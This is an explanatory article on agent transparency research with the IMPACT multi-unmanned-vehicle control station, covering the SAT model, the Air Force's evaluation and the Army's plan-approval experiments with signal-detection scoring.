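# Agent transparency experiments with the IMPACT multi-unmanned-vehicle planning testbed

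## Background: supervising a planning agent, and the three levels of transparency

IMPACT, short for Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, was a US military research project that began in 2013 and was led by the Air Force Research Laboratory. A UxV is any unmanned vehicle, whether it travels by air, land or water. The project built a simulated control station from which one operator could direct many vehicles with the help of a planning agent, which is software that proposes which vehicles to send to a task and by what route. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory then used a simplified version of the station for experiments on agent transparency, which is, roughly, how well a display lets an operator understand what the agent is proposing and why. The agent was sometimes wrong, and the Army researchers wanted to know whether people would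 catch its mistakes more often if the display also showed its reasoning, the outcomes it projected and its uncertainty about them. They also wanted to know how much more time and mental effort the extra information would require.

### From steering vehicles to approving plans

In 2015, pilots on the ground still controlled most of the US Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft by hand, from waypoint to waypoint, or through a flight management computer. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from the office of the Air Force's chief scientist, Mica Endsley, listed what the service hoped to gain by giving more of that work to software: lower manning costs, longer reach, quicker reactions when time is short, and missions in places where jamming makes a direct radio link unreliable. A larger fleet does not save labour if each vehicle needs its own pilot, so the number of operators per vehicle has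 to fall.

Some of this is now in use on the battlefield. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map, software calculates collision-free routes for a group of drones, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry says one assault battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month using the system, but it gives no comparison with units that lacked it. The US Department of War is developing an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" that would let one operator command a mixed fleet, according to a department statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026).

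Suppose radar at a coastal base picks up an unidentified vessel heading for the harbour at night. An operator steering the vehicles manually would choose a drone, fly it out, look through its camera and only then turn to the boats. With a planning agent, the operator instead asks for an inspection of the vessel, which in IMPACT means calling a "play", a template for a common task. The agent soon proposes a plan in which drone 2 flies around the northern headland to film the vessel while boat 4 sets out from the far pier to meet it. The operator then accepts the plan, changes it or chooses another.

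That last step matters because the operator remains responsible. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, a review of the Army laboratory's research, insist that ultimate control of a combat system rests with a human. They cite a 2012 Pentagon directive requiring the interfaces of autonomous weapons to be "readily understandable to trained operators". They also argue that, although the agent may have the more precise algorithm for a technical problem such as routing, the human better understands politics and objectives that shift during a mission. For example, the operator at the base may have heard ten minutes ago that a local trawler has lost its radio.

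People are poor supervisors of automation. According to the US Air Force report, a person's vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes of monitoring, and someone who watches a process takes in less about it than someone who carries it out. When the automation fails, the supervisor notices late and then needs more time to find out what has happened. Advice from software does not always help. People combine a recommendation with what they already know, which can lengthen the decision, and a faulty recommendation makes a mistake more likely. Aids that critique a plan after the human has made it are more promising, according to the report, because the software can no longer bias the human towards its own solution.

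Adding vehicles makes supervision even harder. Engineers can estimate how long a vehicle can safely go without attention and how long the operator needs to attend to it. Barnes and colleagues doubt that these estimates are much use in combat, where the demands on an operator are unpredictable.

All these difficulties get worse when the operator sees only the proposed routes. The operator may overrule a good plan because they don't know that the nearer boat the agent passed over has no night camera, or approve a bad one because they don't know that the drone's route is based on a weather report that is hours old. Missing equipment and outdated weather data are both examples in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), the Army Research Laboratory report that supplied the theory for the later experiments.

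### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Approving the bad plan would be misuse of the agent, and overruling the good one would be disuse. The terms come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. *Trust in automation*, published by Lee and See in 2004, gives a real example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused automation when they failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

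Lee and See attribute such errors partly to poorly calibrated trust. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. The base's operator would show calibrated trust by relying on the agent's routes when the weather data were fresh and checking them when the data were old. If she overtrusted the agent, she would accept the route based on old weather data without checking it, and if she distrusted the agent, she would redo every route by hand.

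Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action. Someone may trust the agent but not rely on it, because there is no time to engage it or because doing so isn't worth the effort. A trust questionnaire and a count of accepted plans therefore measure different things, and their results can diverge. Chen and colleagues blur this distinction a little by assigning a state of trust to each combination of whether the agent was right and whether the operator followed its recommendation. Accepting an accurate recommendation, for example, counts as "calibrated trust". But an operator who accepts every recommendation will also accept the accurate ones, so distinguishing good judgement from habitual acceptance requires a series of decisions in which the agent is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

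### Endsley's levels and the SAT model

In 1995, Endsley published a widely used theory of situation awareness, meaning a person's knowledge of the state of a changing environment. It has three levels, each building on the one before. The operator first perceives basic elements, such as a radar contact and its speed and heading. She then comprehends what they mean together, for example that the contact has left the shipping lane and is moving toward the fuel pier. Finally, she projects what will happen next, for example that the contact will reach the pier in 15 minutes.

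Chen and colleagues applied this three-part division to the agent's display in their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. They defined agent transparency as an interface's capacity to let an operator understand an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. The SAT model's levels describe what the agent should show about its own plan, whereas Endsley's describe what a person needs to know about the world.

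| Level | Situation awareness (the operator's knowledge) | SAT model (the agent's display) | The plan for the suspicious vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perception of the basic elements | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | Drone 2 and boat 4, with their routes drawn on the map |
| 2 | Comprehension of what the elements mean together | The agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account | Boat 1 is nearer but has no night camera; drone 2 has enough fuel to stay overhead |
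| 3 | Projection of what will happen next | Projected outcomes, likelihood of success, and uncertainty about both | The drone arrives in 4 minutes and the boat in 11, but an old weather report makes the drone's time unsure |

The model also draws on Lee's proposal that a system should show its purpose, process and performance, along with the history of all three. Some of the model's human-sounding vocabulary comes from another source, a way of building software agents out of beliefs, desires and intentions. "Reasoning" at Level 2 means little more than the factors that went into the plan: fuel, speed, sensors, terrain and the trade-offs between alternatives.

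Since the definition concerns the interface, an agent can count as transparent while its algorithm stays hidden. Barnes and colleagues make this point about IMPACT, where the operator could not see the agent's processing but could use a graph to compare the resulting options by fuel consumption, time to target and similar measures. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the reasons on the screen are the ones that produced the plan. This may be a small worry for a planner that optimises over a handful of known constraints, but it limits what "understanding the agent" can mean here.

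Much of the 2014 report covers how to display this information. For Level 1, Chen and colleagues point to an earlier prototype that showed a proposed route as a dashed line and made it solid once the operator confirmed it. For Level 2, they borrow an idea from the designers Kilgore and Voshell, who make a vehicle's icon larger the sooner it can reach the target and use the icon's opacity to show how well its equipment suits the task. The operator could then see at a glance why the agent had skipped boat 1. Level 3 displays might use a timeline with a row for each vehicle, and wide margins around a projected path where the agent is uncertain.

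### What Chen and colleagues expected in 2014

No IMPACT data existed when the report came out in April 2014. Chen and colleagues reasoned from earlier research on automation, and they stated fairly explicitly what they expected to happen when an agent shows more information.

Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise, because an operator with more on the screen has more to read and process. They also thought the display could limit the increase by doing some of the operator's calculations. For example, if the screen shows boat 4's arrival time, the operator does not have to work it out from distance and speed. Projections of success, which belong to Level 3, are calculations of this sort. On this reasoning, Level 3 should take less effort than the amount of added material suggests, whereas a list of reasons at Level 2 is mostly extra reading. They did not estimate the size of either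 effect, and they ended by calling for studies of workload.

Chen and colleagues were openly unsure how to present uncertainty, which the 2014 model counts as part of Level 3, and the studies they reviewed had mixed results. In work by Bass and colleagues on automated air traffic control, a graphic display of uncertainty helped people more than a bare probability estimate did, but adding the projected flight path to the display did not significantly improve accuracy. Erev and colleagues found that people made worse bets on basketball games when given numerical probabilities than when given verbal cues. Chen and colleagues cautiously advised using ranges and graphics rather than single numbers, training users to read them, and, in military settings, stating the chance of success, because people take greater risks when the same odds appear as a chance of loss.

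They claimed that a more transparent display should produce better calibrated trust, which should improve operators' decisions about when to accept the agent's plan and, as a result, performance. "It is not expected that trust will increase with transparency", they wrote; an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They had some evidence for the general idea. Neyedli and colleagues had found that people relied on automation more appropriately when the interface revealed its reliability. Rovira and colleagues, who marked the reliability of each information source in green, yellow or red, found that performance held up better under heavy task demands. A higher average score on a trust questionnaire is therefore a success for the SAT model only if the agent deserved more trust than people had been giving it.

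A later restatement by the same research group, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), makes the prediction harder to test. It argues that an agent that reveals its uncertainty can gain trust even when it is not very reliable, because operators come to trust its assessment of its own limits. This is plausible, but if showing uncertainty may either lower trust (the operator sees the weakness) or raise it (the operator values the candour), almost any change in the trust ratings will fit the theory. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the operators' choices.

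Transparency might also improve operators' choices without changing their trust in the agent. In an example from the 2018 paper, an agent bases its plan on three constraints, and the operator, who has seen intelligence reports that the agent lacks, tells it to ignore one of them. At the base, the agent might route boat 4 the long way round to avoid a wreck that a salvage crew removed yesterday. An operator who sees that reason and knows the wreck is gone will tell the agent to ignore it, and her general opinion of the agent will hardly matter. An experiment in which accuracy rises with transparency therefore does not by itself show that trust was the cause.

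The SAT model's remaining prediction departs from Endsley's theory, in which each level of situation awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues argued that transparency may not work this way, because its three levels are different aspects of a plan and an operator may not need all of them. When time is short, the proposed action (Level 1) and its projected outcome (Level 3) might be enough for a sound decision. With the vessel eleven minutes from the pier, the operator may only need to know that boat 4 is going and will get there in time, and can learn later why the agent passed over boat 1. If the prediction is right, designers could leave Level 2 off a crowded screen. Testing it requires a display that shows Levels 1 and 3 without Level 2, because an experiment that only adds the levels in order cannot show whether Level 2 was necessary.

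## The IMPACT control station and the Air Force's test of it, 2013 to 2017

IMPACT was part of the Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative, a US Department of Defense programme that funded research on autonomous systems in military settings. The Pentagon's assistant secretary for research and engineering provided the money, according to Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues (2021) in *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces*. The funding covered fiscal years 2014 to 2016, the first of which began in October 2013.

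The Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Laboratory, the Naval Research Laboratory and the Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command (SPAWAR) took part, according to *Human-Automation Interface Research at 711HPW* (Hughes, 2015), a slide presentation from an Air Force research wing. Their stated aim was to make the team of operator and software as agile as possible, meaning quick to change its plans when the situation changes.

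The Air Force laboratory, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, led work on the operator's displays and controls, the planning agent, the software framework that connected the parts, and the evaluation. Draper, Calhoun and other laboratory researchers and contractors describe all four in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (IMPACT)* (2017). SPAWAR's Pacific centre supported the design of a task manager, an on-screen list of the jobs waiting for the operator and the software. At the Army laboratory, Barnes and colleagues thought the initiative's projects suited research on transparency and trust because they were realistic and complex and put operators under time pressure.

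The station is designed around a playbook, as in team sports, where a coach calls a play by name and the players know their parts. An IMPACT operator can likewise give only the type of play and the place, and leave the rest to the software. She can also specify some of the details, build a play from scratch or steer a vehicle by hand. Draper and colleagues wanted the operator to keep the authority to choose among these options, partly to avoid "automation surprises", where a system does something its user did not expect.

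### From the alert to the finished play

Suppose the unidentified vessel approaches the harbour while an IMPACT operator is on duty. She directs twelve simulated vehicles, four each in the air, on the ground and on the water, and most of them are patrolling. Her upper central screen shows a live map of the vehicles and their routes. The lower one is a touchscreen with a second map, which the designers called the sandbox because she can try out plans there before any vehicle acts on them. The screen on the left shows reference material, and the one on the right shows video from the vehicles. A sensor operator elsewhere watches the video and reports to her by chat or radio, so she doesn't have to study it herself.

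The alert arrives as a chat message. The task manager lists it, along with the steps the base's checklist prescribes for an unknown watercraft. When the operator selects a step, the task manager shows either more detailed instructions or a button for the appropriate play. Its designers hoped the list would help people who forget what they were doing when they are interrupted.

The operator can also call the play without the task manager. She can choose it from a panel of icons for 25 base-defence plays. Each icon is a circle containing a symbol for the job (a plus sign for watching a point, a line for a road, a square for an area), and marks around the rim show which kinds of vehicle take part. She can also right-click on a place or vehicle on the map to open a ring-shaped menu of only the plays that make sense for it. She can use a mouse, touch the screen, or press a foot pedal and speak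 the name of the play and the location.

The planning agent can start from that alone, but the operator can also enter the weather, the visibility or the size of the target, and ask for the fastest plan or the one that uses the least fuel.

The agent then breaks the play into smaller tasks and passes them to a separate program, the route planner, which works out how long each task would take, how much fuel it would use and whether communications would be a problem. The agent adds these results to a cognitive domain ontology, a tree of the features a plan can have, with rules that connect them. One rule might be that an inspection at night requires a night camera, which would exclude boat 1. The agent then searches for every combination of features that satisfies all the rules. If it finds none, it notifies the operator.

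If several plans remain, the agent ranks them with an objective function, a formula that scores each plan, and picks a Pareto-optimal one. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better on one criterion without being worse on another. Several plans can be Pareto-optimal at once. For example, boat 4 might reach the vessel sooner while boat 3 burns less fuel, and the operator's preference for speed or fuel economy then helps determine which ranks higher. The agent ranks plans using only the information it has, so it could rank a detour around the salvaged wreck first even if its calculations were correct.

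The operator sees the plans in a list and on the sandbox map, where dashed lines mark routes still under consideration. She compares the plans on the station's trade-off graph, then accepts, edits or cancels one.

Once the operator accepts the plan, the agent sends it to the route planner, which programs the autopilots and steers the sensors. Another program, the plan monitor, checks the vehicles' progress and alerts the operator if, for instance, a vehicle enters a restricted zone or will not arrive on time. When the job is finished, the agent tells the operator, who can then edit, suspend or cancel the play. Sometimes the agent starts the process itself by suggesting a play for a vehicle already in a useful place, such as a drone near the fuel dump.

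### Fusion and the display of the agent's reasons

The operator sees one program, but the agent, the route planner, the plan monitor, the vehicle simulator and the chat system are separate pieces of software that don't all use the same message format. *Fusion* (Rowe, Spriggs and Hooper, 2015) describes the framework that joined them. Each program publishes its messages to a central hub, and any other program can subscribe to the messages it needs. Developers can therefore replace one component with little effect on the others.

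Fusion also made the display easy to alter. A developer could write a module that overrode one part of the interface without changing the original code. Rowe and colleagues give the example of a project replacing the vehicle symbol throughout the station with its own design, using a single line of code. Researchers studying interfaces can therefore load different modules and compare the resulting displays on the same underlying system. Teams outside Wright-Patterson sent in their changes once a week, and the core team merged them into a shared version.

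The framework logged every click and keystroke, which let researchers calculate how quickly and accurately someone had responded to a request. Its developers also wanted to record the state of each component about 30 times a second, so that an experimenter could replay a session, or an operator could pause and rewind to review an earlier event while the other screens kept showing the vehicles in real time.

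Rowe and colleagues call Fusion "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense from the SAT model. They mean that the programs are connected so smoothly that the operator does not notice the connections, and all the deliberation appears to take place inside Fusion. This makes the station easier to use, but it can also hide the source of a mistake. If boat 4 takes a strange route, the operator may not know whether the agent chose the wrong boat or the route planner drew a poor path for the right boat.

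Operators could learn a good deal from the station about the plans themselves. They could study the map and the graph, and they could ask questions aloud, such as which vehicle could get to the flight line fastest, and receive an answer in speech and text. The plan monitor's display showed how each play was progressing compared with what the operator had been led to expect.

The control station revealed less about the agent's reasons. The graph compares the results of the agent's calculations, and the operator has to infer from them what the agent was trying to achieve. The agent discards any plan that breaks a rule before it offers the rest for comparison, so an operator who wonders why the nearer boat is missing will not find boat 1 or its lack of a night camera on the graph. The task manager did not explain the agent's reasoning either, because its designers meant it to show who was doing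 which job and left explanation to other tools. The Air Force team was also still working on uncertainty, which Draper and colleagues list among the improvements under way after the evaluation.

### Testing the station

The Air Force team tested an early version, with 13 plays and six vehicles, on seven volunteers who had flown drones or defended air bases. Six of them completed a 20-minute mission. Rowe and colleagues report that all the participants gave positive feedback, but the controls had problems. Only one operator tried to call plays by touch during the mission, and he never completed one correctly. The speech software got about 22 per cent of words wrong, even in phrases it was supposed to recognise. The team enlarged the selectable area of the icons, expanded the speech vocabulary from 84 words to 322 and doubled the number of vehicles.

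Kyle Behymer, Michael Patzek and Allen Rowe then ran a larger evaluation, which Draper and colleagues reported in 2017. It compared IMPACT with a baseline system that represented the state of the art at the start of the project. The baseline had the same route planner and an interface for it, but operators had to choose the vehicles themselves and had no plays, plan monitoring or speech control.

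Eight people took part, four on active duty and four who had left the military. Six had piloted unmanned aircraft, one had operated the sensors on them, and one was an expert in base defence. After a full day of training, each returned for four one-hour missions, two with IMPACT and two with the baseline. Each pair had one simple mission and one complex mission, which differed in the number and timing of their tasks. Half the participants used IMPACT first and half the baseline, so that practice would not favour either system.

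Besides responding to threats, participants had to do routine work, such as photographing all four sides of a building at set intervals, sending an aircraft to scout ahead of a ground vehicle, and answering the commander's questions, such as how long it would take to stage a show of force at Gate 3. The eight participants called 388 plays across the two IMPACT missions, or about 24 per person per hour.

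Participants did better on several measures of mission performance with IMPACT than with the baseline, and they needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to carry out a play. They also rated IMPACT higher on all ten items of the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, and the difference in overall score was statistically significant. Their ratings of its value to future operations and its ability to help with workload were significantly higher too. All eight participants gave IMPACT the highest mark for value, and seven did so for workload.

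Draper and colleagues give no means, effect sizes or test statistics for these results, and they don't name the measures of mission performance on which IMPACT did better. A reader therefore cannot tell whether IMPACT saved an operator a few seconds per task or several minutes. The direction of the results is still fairly convincing. Every participant used both systems, so differences in skill between people cannot explain the advantage, and with only eight participants a difference has to be quite large or quite consistent to reach significance.

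Some of the findings are also weaker than they appear. The fall in mouse clicks follows almost directly from the design, since an operator whose software picks the vehicles has fewer things to click on. It shows that the automation worked as intended, but it isn't evidence of better decisions. For the workload rating, participants judged how much the station helped them rather than reporting after each mission how hard they had worked. Almost everyone gave the top mark, so the scale could not capture differences between their opinions. The participants also knew which system was new, and members of the team that built it ran the test. Alternating the order of the systems does not remove the possible bias from either.

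Speech control was one of the features the baseline lacked, but it is very unlikely to explain IMPACT's advantage in launching plays, because participants called only three of the 388 plays by speech. They called none by touch and used the mouse for the rest, mostly through the ring-shaped menu on the map. Speech recognition remained poor, with an error rate of about 23 per cent on phrases within its grammar and 34 per cent overall. Two operators who called plays by voice failed to confirm them, and those plays took 14 minutes on average to complete. Speech was more useful for asking questions, and operators used it to get most of the information the commander wanted.

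The agent's recommendations, the plays, the plan monitor and their displays remain possible causes. The evaluation cannot separate their effects because participants had either all of them or none. An operator might have done better with IMPACT because the graph helped her understand the agent's plans, or equally because the agent picked suitable boats and she accepted whatever it proposed. In the second case, a version of IMPACT without the graph might have produced the same scores.

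Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing two displays that use the same agent and the same plans, with one showing more of the agent's reasons. The Air Force team also did not vary whether the agent was right, so its results cannot show how often people caught a mistake or overruled a good plan.

An hour-long mission is poorly suited to counting such errors because the operator's early choices affect what happens later. If she sends boat 4 to the harbour mouth at the start, it won't be available when a second vessel appears on the other side of the base, and the best plan for her will differ from the best plan for someone who kept it at the pier. A fair comparison needs everyone to face the same decisions with the same correct answers. It also needs more than eight people, because a few extra lines of explanation on a screen are likely to make a smaller difference than an entire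 planning agent.

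## How the Army turned plan approval into a laboratory task

The Army researchers replaced the hour-long mission with a series of separate decisions. In each one, the participant read what the commander wanted and chose between two plans. The researchers had decided beforehand which plan was right, so they could count how often people accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues first used this task in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues repeated it with a revised display in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). Members of both teams describe the shared procedure in a chapter of Savage-Knepshield and Chen's *Advances in Human Factors in Robots and Unmanned Systems* (2017).

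The participant, a college student, plays the operator of six vehicles, two each in the air, on the ground and on the water. This is half the fleet of the full control station, and the screen is adapted from the station's Fusion display. A simulated commander sets the missions. The planning agent is also simulated, and the researchers can quickly reconfigure it to show more or less about its plans.

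For every mission, the agent recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as a back-up. Plan A is the right choice in five out of eight missions, and Plan B in the other three. The agent's mistakes all occur because the operator has received new intelligence, or an update to the commander's intent, that the agent has not, as in the example of the salvaged wreck.

### Two missions, one with a bad recommendation

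Before each mission, the participant monitors the vehicles' positions and status while four messages arrive. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, lists patrol reports, vehicle updates, and messages from the commander. Only two of the four messages are relevant to the coming decision. The participant reads all four before she knows the mission, so she can't yet tell which two to remember.

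Bhaskara quotes some of the on-screen text from the second experiment. In it, the agent proposes sending Hawk, the fastest aircraft, and Panther, a ground vehicle with technology for avoiding pedestrians, to search for a man. The two missions below use those vehicles, but the messages and the back-up plan are made up for illustration.

In the first mission, the participant learns that fog is settling on the base road, a boat has finished refuelling, the north gate is quiet, and the commander wants patrols to reach any intruder within minutes. The participant is then ordered to find a man near the road. Plan A, which the agent recommends, sends the aircraft Hawk and the ground vehicle Panther. Plan B sends the slower aircraft and the other ground vehicle, whose sensors cover a wider area but work badly in fog. The participant should accept Plan A because of the fog and the commander's demand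 for a fast response.

The second mission has the same order, the same two plans, and the same messages about the boat and the gate, but the patrol now reports that the fog has cleared. The commander now suspects that several men are hiding near the road and wants the vehicles to search the whole area, even if they take longer to arrive. The agent has received neither the patrol's report nor the commander's message. It recommends Hawk and Panther again, but the right answer is Plan B.

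A display with only Level 1 information shows the participant which vehicles would go and by what route. She has to remember that Hawk is fast and that the other aircraft sees more. With Level 2, she can read that the agent chose Hawk for its speed, and she may notice that the commander no longer wants speed. Level 3 might add that Hawk will arrive first. In the second experiment, the lines about uncertainty also gave the agent's assumptions. According to one line, the search might take any length of time and the agent assumed it would be short, which would be a useful warning to someone who had just read about several men in hiding.

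In both missions, the reasons the agent displays are all true. Hawk, for example, is the fastest aircraft. The participant therefore only has to notice that the agent's reasoning leaves something out, not find errors in what it includes. Real agents can fail in other ways, such as listing a sensor that a vehicle doesn't have, and the task cannot show whether a transparent display would help people catch such errors. A confident but false explanation might even make people less likely to catch them.

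Rejecting the recommendation is also easier than it would be at a real base. Whenever Plan A is wrong, Plan B is right, so a participant who suspects that Plan A is wrong can choose Plan B without checking whether it will work. The participant also can't revise Plan A. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* contrasts the students' task with the full station, where trained personnel could revise the constraints behind a plan and ask for more of the agent's rationale. It suggests adding a chat box through which the participant could pass information to the agent. In the second mission, the participant could then have told the agent what the commander wanted, and the agent might have produced a good plan.

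### Scoring the choices

Chen and colleagues had classified such decisions in their 2014 report using signal detection theory, which analyses how well a person can tell a signal, such as a faint tone, from background noise. Here the "signal" is an accurate recommendation. The table gives their classification, with a last column that applies it to the two-plan task.

| Agent's recommendation | Operator's response | Use of the agent | Signal detection term | In the two-plan task |
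|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use | Hit | Chooses A when A is right |
| Right | Overrides it and adjusts the plan wrongly | Disuse | Miss | Chooses B when A is right |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse | False alarm | Chooses A when B is right |
| Wrong | Overrides it and adjusts the plan correctly | Proper disuse | Correct rejection | Chooses B when B is right |
| Wrong | Overrides it but adjusts the plan wrongly | Error | Error | Cannot occur |

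A "false alarm" in this table means the operator mistakenly accepted a bad plan. The false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley blamed for disuse are different because they come from the automation.

The chapter in Savage-Knepshield and Chen's volume scores two of these outcomes, proper use and correct rejection. The rates for the other two follow by subtraction, since a participant who accepted 80 per cent of the right recommendations rejected the other 20 per cent.

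Both rates matter because a participant can get a respectable total without thinking. Someone who always accepts Plan A is right in five missions out of eight, or 62.5 per cent, even if she never reads a message, so a score of 65 per cent is barely better than blind acceptance. Choosing at random would average 50 per cent, and always choosing Plan B would give 37.5 per cent.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate an operator's ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones from her general willingness to accept them. Let H be the proportion of right recommendations that she accepts, and F the proportion of wrong ones. Her overall accuracy in this task is

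(5/8) × H + (3/8) × (1 − F).

The theory assumes that each recommendation gives her some impression of how good the plan is. Right plans make a better impression on average, but the impressions vary, and some bad plans look better than some good ones. She accepts when the impression is strong enough to pass her personal threshold. If the impressions from right and wrong plans follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves of the same width, H and F are enough to estimate both the distance between the curves and the position of the threshold:

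d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.40) is about −0.25. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the two curves. It is zero for an operator who accepts wrong plans as often as right ones, and it grows as she gets better at telling them apart. The second, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means she leans towards accepting plans.

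Suppose an operator using a plain display accepts 80 per cent of right recommendations and 40 per cent of wrong ones. The table compares her results with what might happen after she switches to a more transparent display. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented case | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain display | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 | 72.5% |
| New display helps her distinguish the plans | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.96 | −0.30 | 84.4% |
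| New display makes her accept more often | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.11 | −0.73 | 72.4% |

Proper use rises from 80 to 90 per cent with either version of the new display. With one version, the operator also gets better at catching bad plans, d′ nearly doubles, and she gets about 12 more missions right in every hundred. With the other, she only lowers her threshold for accepting plans, so she accepts more good plans and more bad ones, and the gains and losses almost cancel out.

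Her accuracy with the plain display was close to the highest she could reach without getting better at telling the plans apart. If d′ stays at 1.09, no choice of threshold raises her accuracy above about 73 per cent. If the theory's assumptions hold, a display that lifts accuracy well beyond that must have helped her distinguish the plans better.

The Army researchers reported the rates but did not compute d′ or c. A reader can estimate both from the published averages, although d′ calculated from average rates is not quite the same as the average of the participants' d′ values. Individual values would have been crude because, in the first experiment, each participant completed eight missions with each display, and the recommendation was wrong in only three of them. A participant's F for each display could therefore only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, and one careless click could move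 it from one value to the next. The z function is infinite at 0 and 1, so d′ cannot be calculated in those cases without a correction.

None of these scores measures how a participant reached her decision. In any single mission, a participant who weighs all four messages and accepts Plan A gets the same score as one who ignores them and accepts it. Chen and colleagues had proposed separating compliance, or whether an operator follows the agent's suggestion, from reliance, which they measured by how many other sources she consults before deciding.

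### Response time and the questionnaires

The simulation also records response time, which is how long the participant takes to choose between the plans. After each block of missions, she answers questions about the agent, the display and her workload.

The trust questionnaire adapts a 2000 questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. According to Bhaskara, the version in the first experiment had 16 items, and participants answered each one for four jobs the system might do: gathering information, analysing and displaying it, suggesting decisions, and carrying out actions. For one item, they rated how deceptive the system was in each job. Answers ranged from 1 ("not at all") through 4 ("neutral") to 7 ("extremely").

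Mercado and colleagues analysed only the answers about analysing information and suggesting decisions, because the experiment did not vary the other two jobs. Separating these two is useful in this task because the agent's displayed reasons are always accurate, while its recommendations are often wrong. A discerning participant should therefore trust its analysis more than its suggestions.

Changes in the trust ratings are harder to interpret. The agent is equally reliable whichever display participants see, so a rise in the ratings could mean either that they have corrected an earlier distrust or that they now overtrust an agent that explains itself well. Researchers can't tell which from the questionnaire, because nobody knows what rating on its seven-point scale corresponds to an agent that is right 62.5 per cent of the time.

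The researchers measured workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the participant thinks she performed. The ratings cover a block of missions, so a few difficult decisions may barely affect them. They also reflect how hard the task felt, so a participant who gives up on a crowded display and accepts Plan A may report a light workload. This is another reason to read the ratings alongside her choices.

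Participants also rated the display on the System Usability Scale, the ten-item questionnaire that the Air Force team had used for the full station. Students in a laboratory had to imagine frequent use to rate one of its statements, "I think that I would like to use this system frequently".

### What the task leaves out

Operators at a real base would often have to decide quickly, but the Army task does not test participants under time pressure. A participant with time to read every line may benefit from a long explanation that a hurried operator would skip. Chen and colleagues had suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, but Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested the idea. She also thought researchers should test whether time pressure or extra work would weaken the benefits of transparency.

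The task also presents one decision at a time. The participant monitors vehicles and messages beforehand, but doesn't face a second intruder while comparing plans for the first. Participants in another Army experiment, by Wright and colleagues, were busier: they guided a convoy with an agent's help while answering messages from command and watching for threats. They accepted fewer incorrect route changes from the agent when it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When it also gave the age of the fog report, the improvement largely disappeared. The age of a report is ambiguous, which may explain this better than the heavy workload does, but the result is still a reason not to assume that more information always helps a busy person.

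The participant's choice has little real consequence. If she sends the wrong vehicles, no real intruder reaches the fuel dump and no commander asks her to explain. An operator with lives at stake might read the explanation more carefully, or she might accept the recommendation because that would be easier to defend afterwards. The task doesn't show which is more likely.

The participants were also students, who lacked the knowledge of trained operators. An operator who has worked with the vehicles for months may already know that Hawk is the fastest, so Level 2 information might help her less than it helps a newcomer. But she might also benefit more from an explanation, because she knows which of the agent's assumptions tend to fail.

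The agent's high error rate is a separate problem, because an attentive participant soon learns to check the agent's advice. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* lists reliable systems, inexperienced operators and heavy workloads as things that encourage people to accept automated advice uncritically. The Army task has inexperienced operators, but its agent is unreliable. An agent good enough to use at a real base would probably make far fewer mistakes, and its operator might have stopped looking for them by the time one occurred.

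Finally, the task does not measure whether the participant understands the agent. Of the five sets of transparency experiments that Bhaskara reviewed, only one tested participants' situation awareness directly, and it concerned a robot that accompanies soldiers on foot. The plan-choice experiments recorded participants' decisions and opinions. If accuracy improves with a fuller display, the participant may have understood the agent's reasoning, or the extra text may have reminded her of a message she had read a minute earlier.

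## The first experiment: adding reasoning, then projection (Mercado and colleagues, 2016)

Mercado and colleagues had each participant complete 24 missions in three blocks of eight, with a different display in each block. A plain display showed only the proposed plan (Level 1). A reasoning display added the factors behind the agent's recommendation (Levels 1 and 2), and a full display also covered projections and uncertainty (Levels 1, 2 and 3). In each block, the agent recommended the wrong plan in three of the eight missions.

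As in the Air Force's evaluation, every participant used every version (a within-subjects design), so differences in participants' ability can't explain different results between the displays. The team also counterbalanced the scenarios so no display always came with the easier missions.

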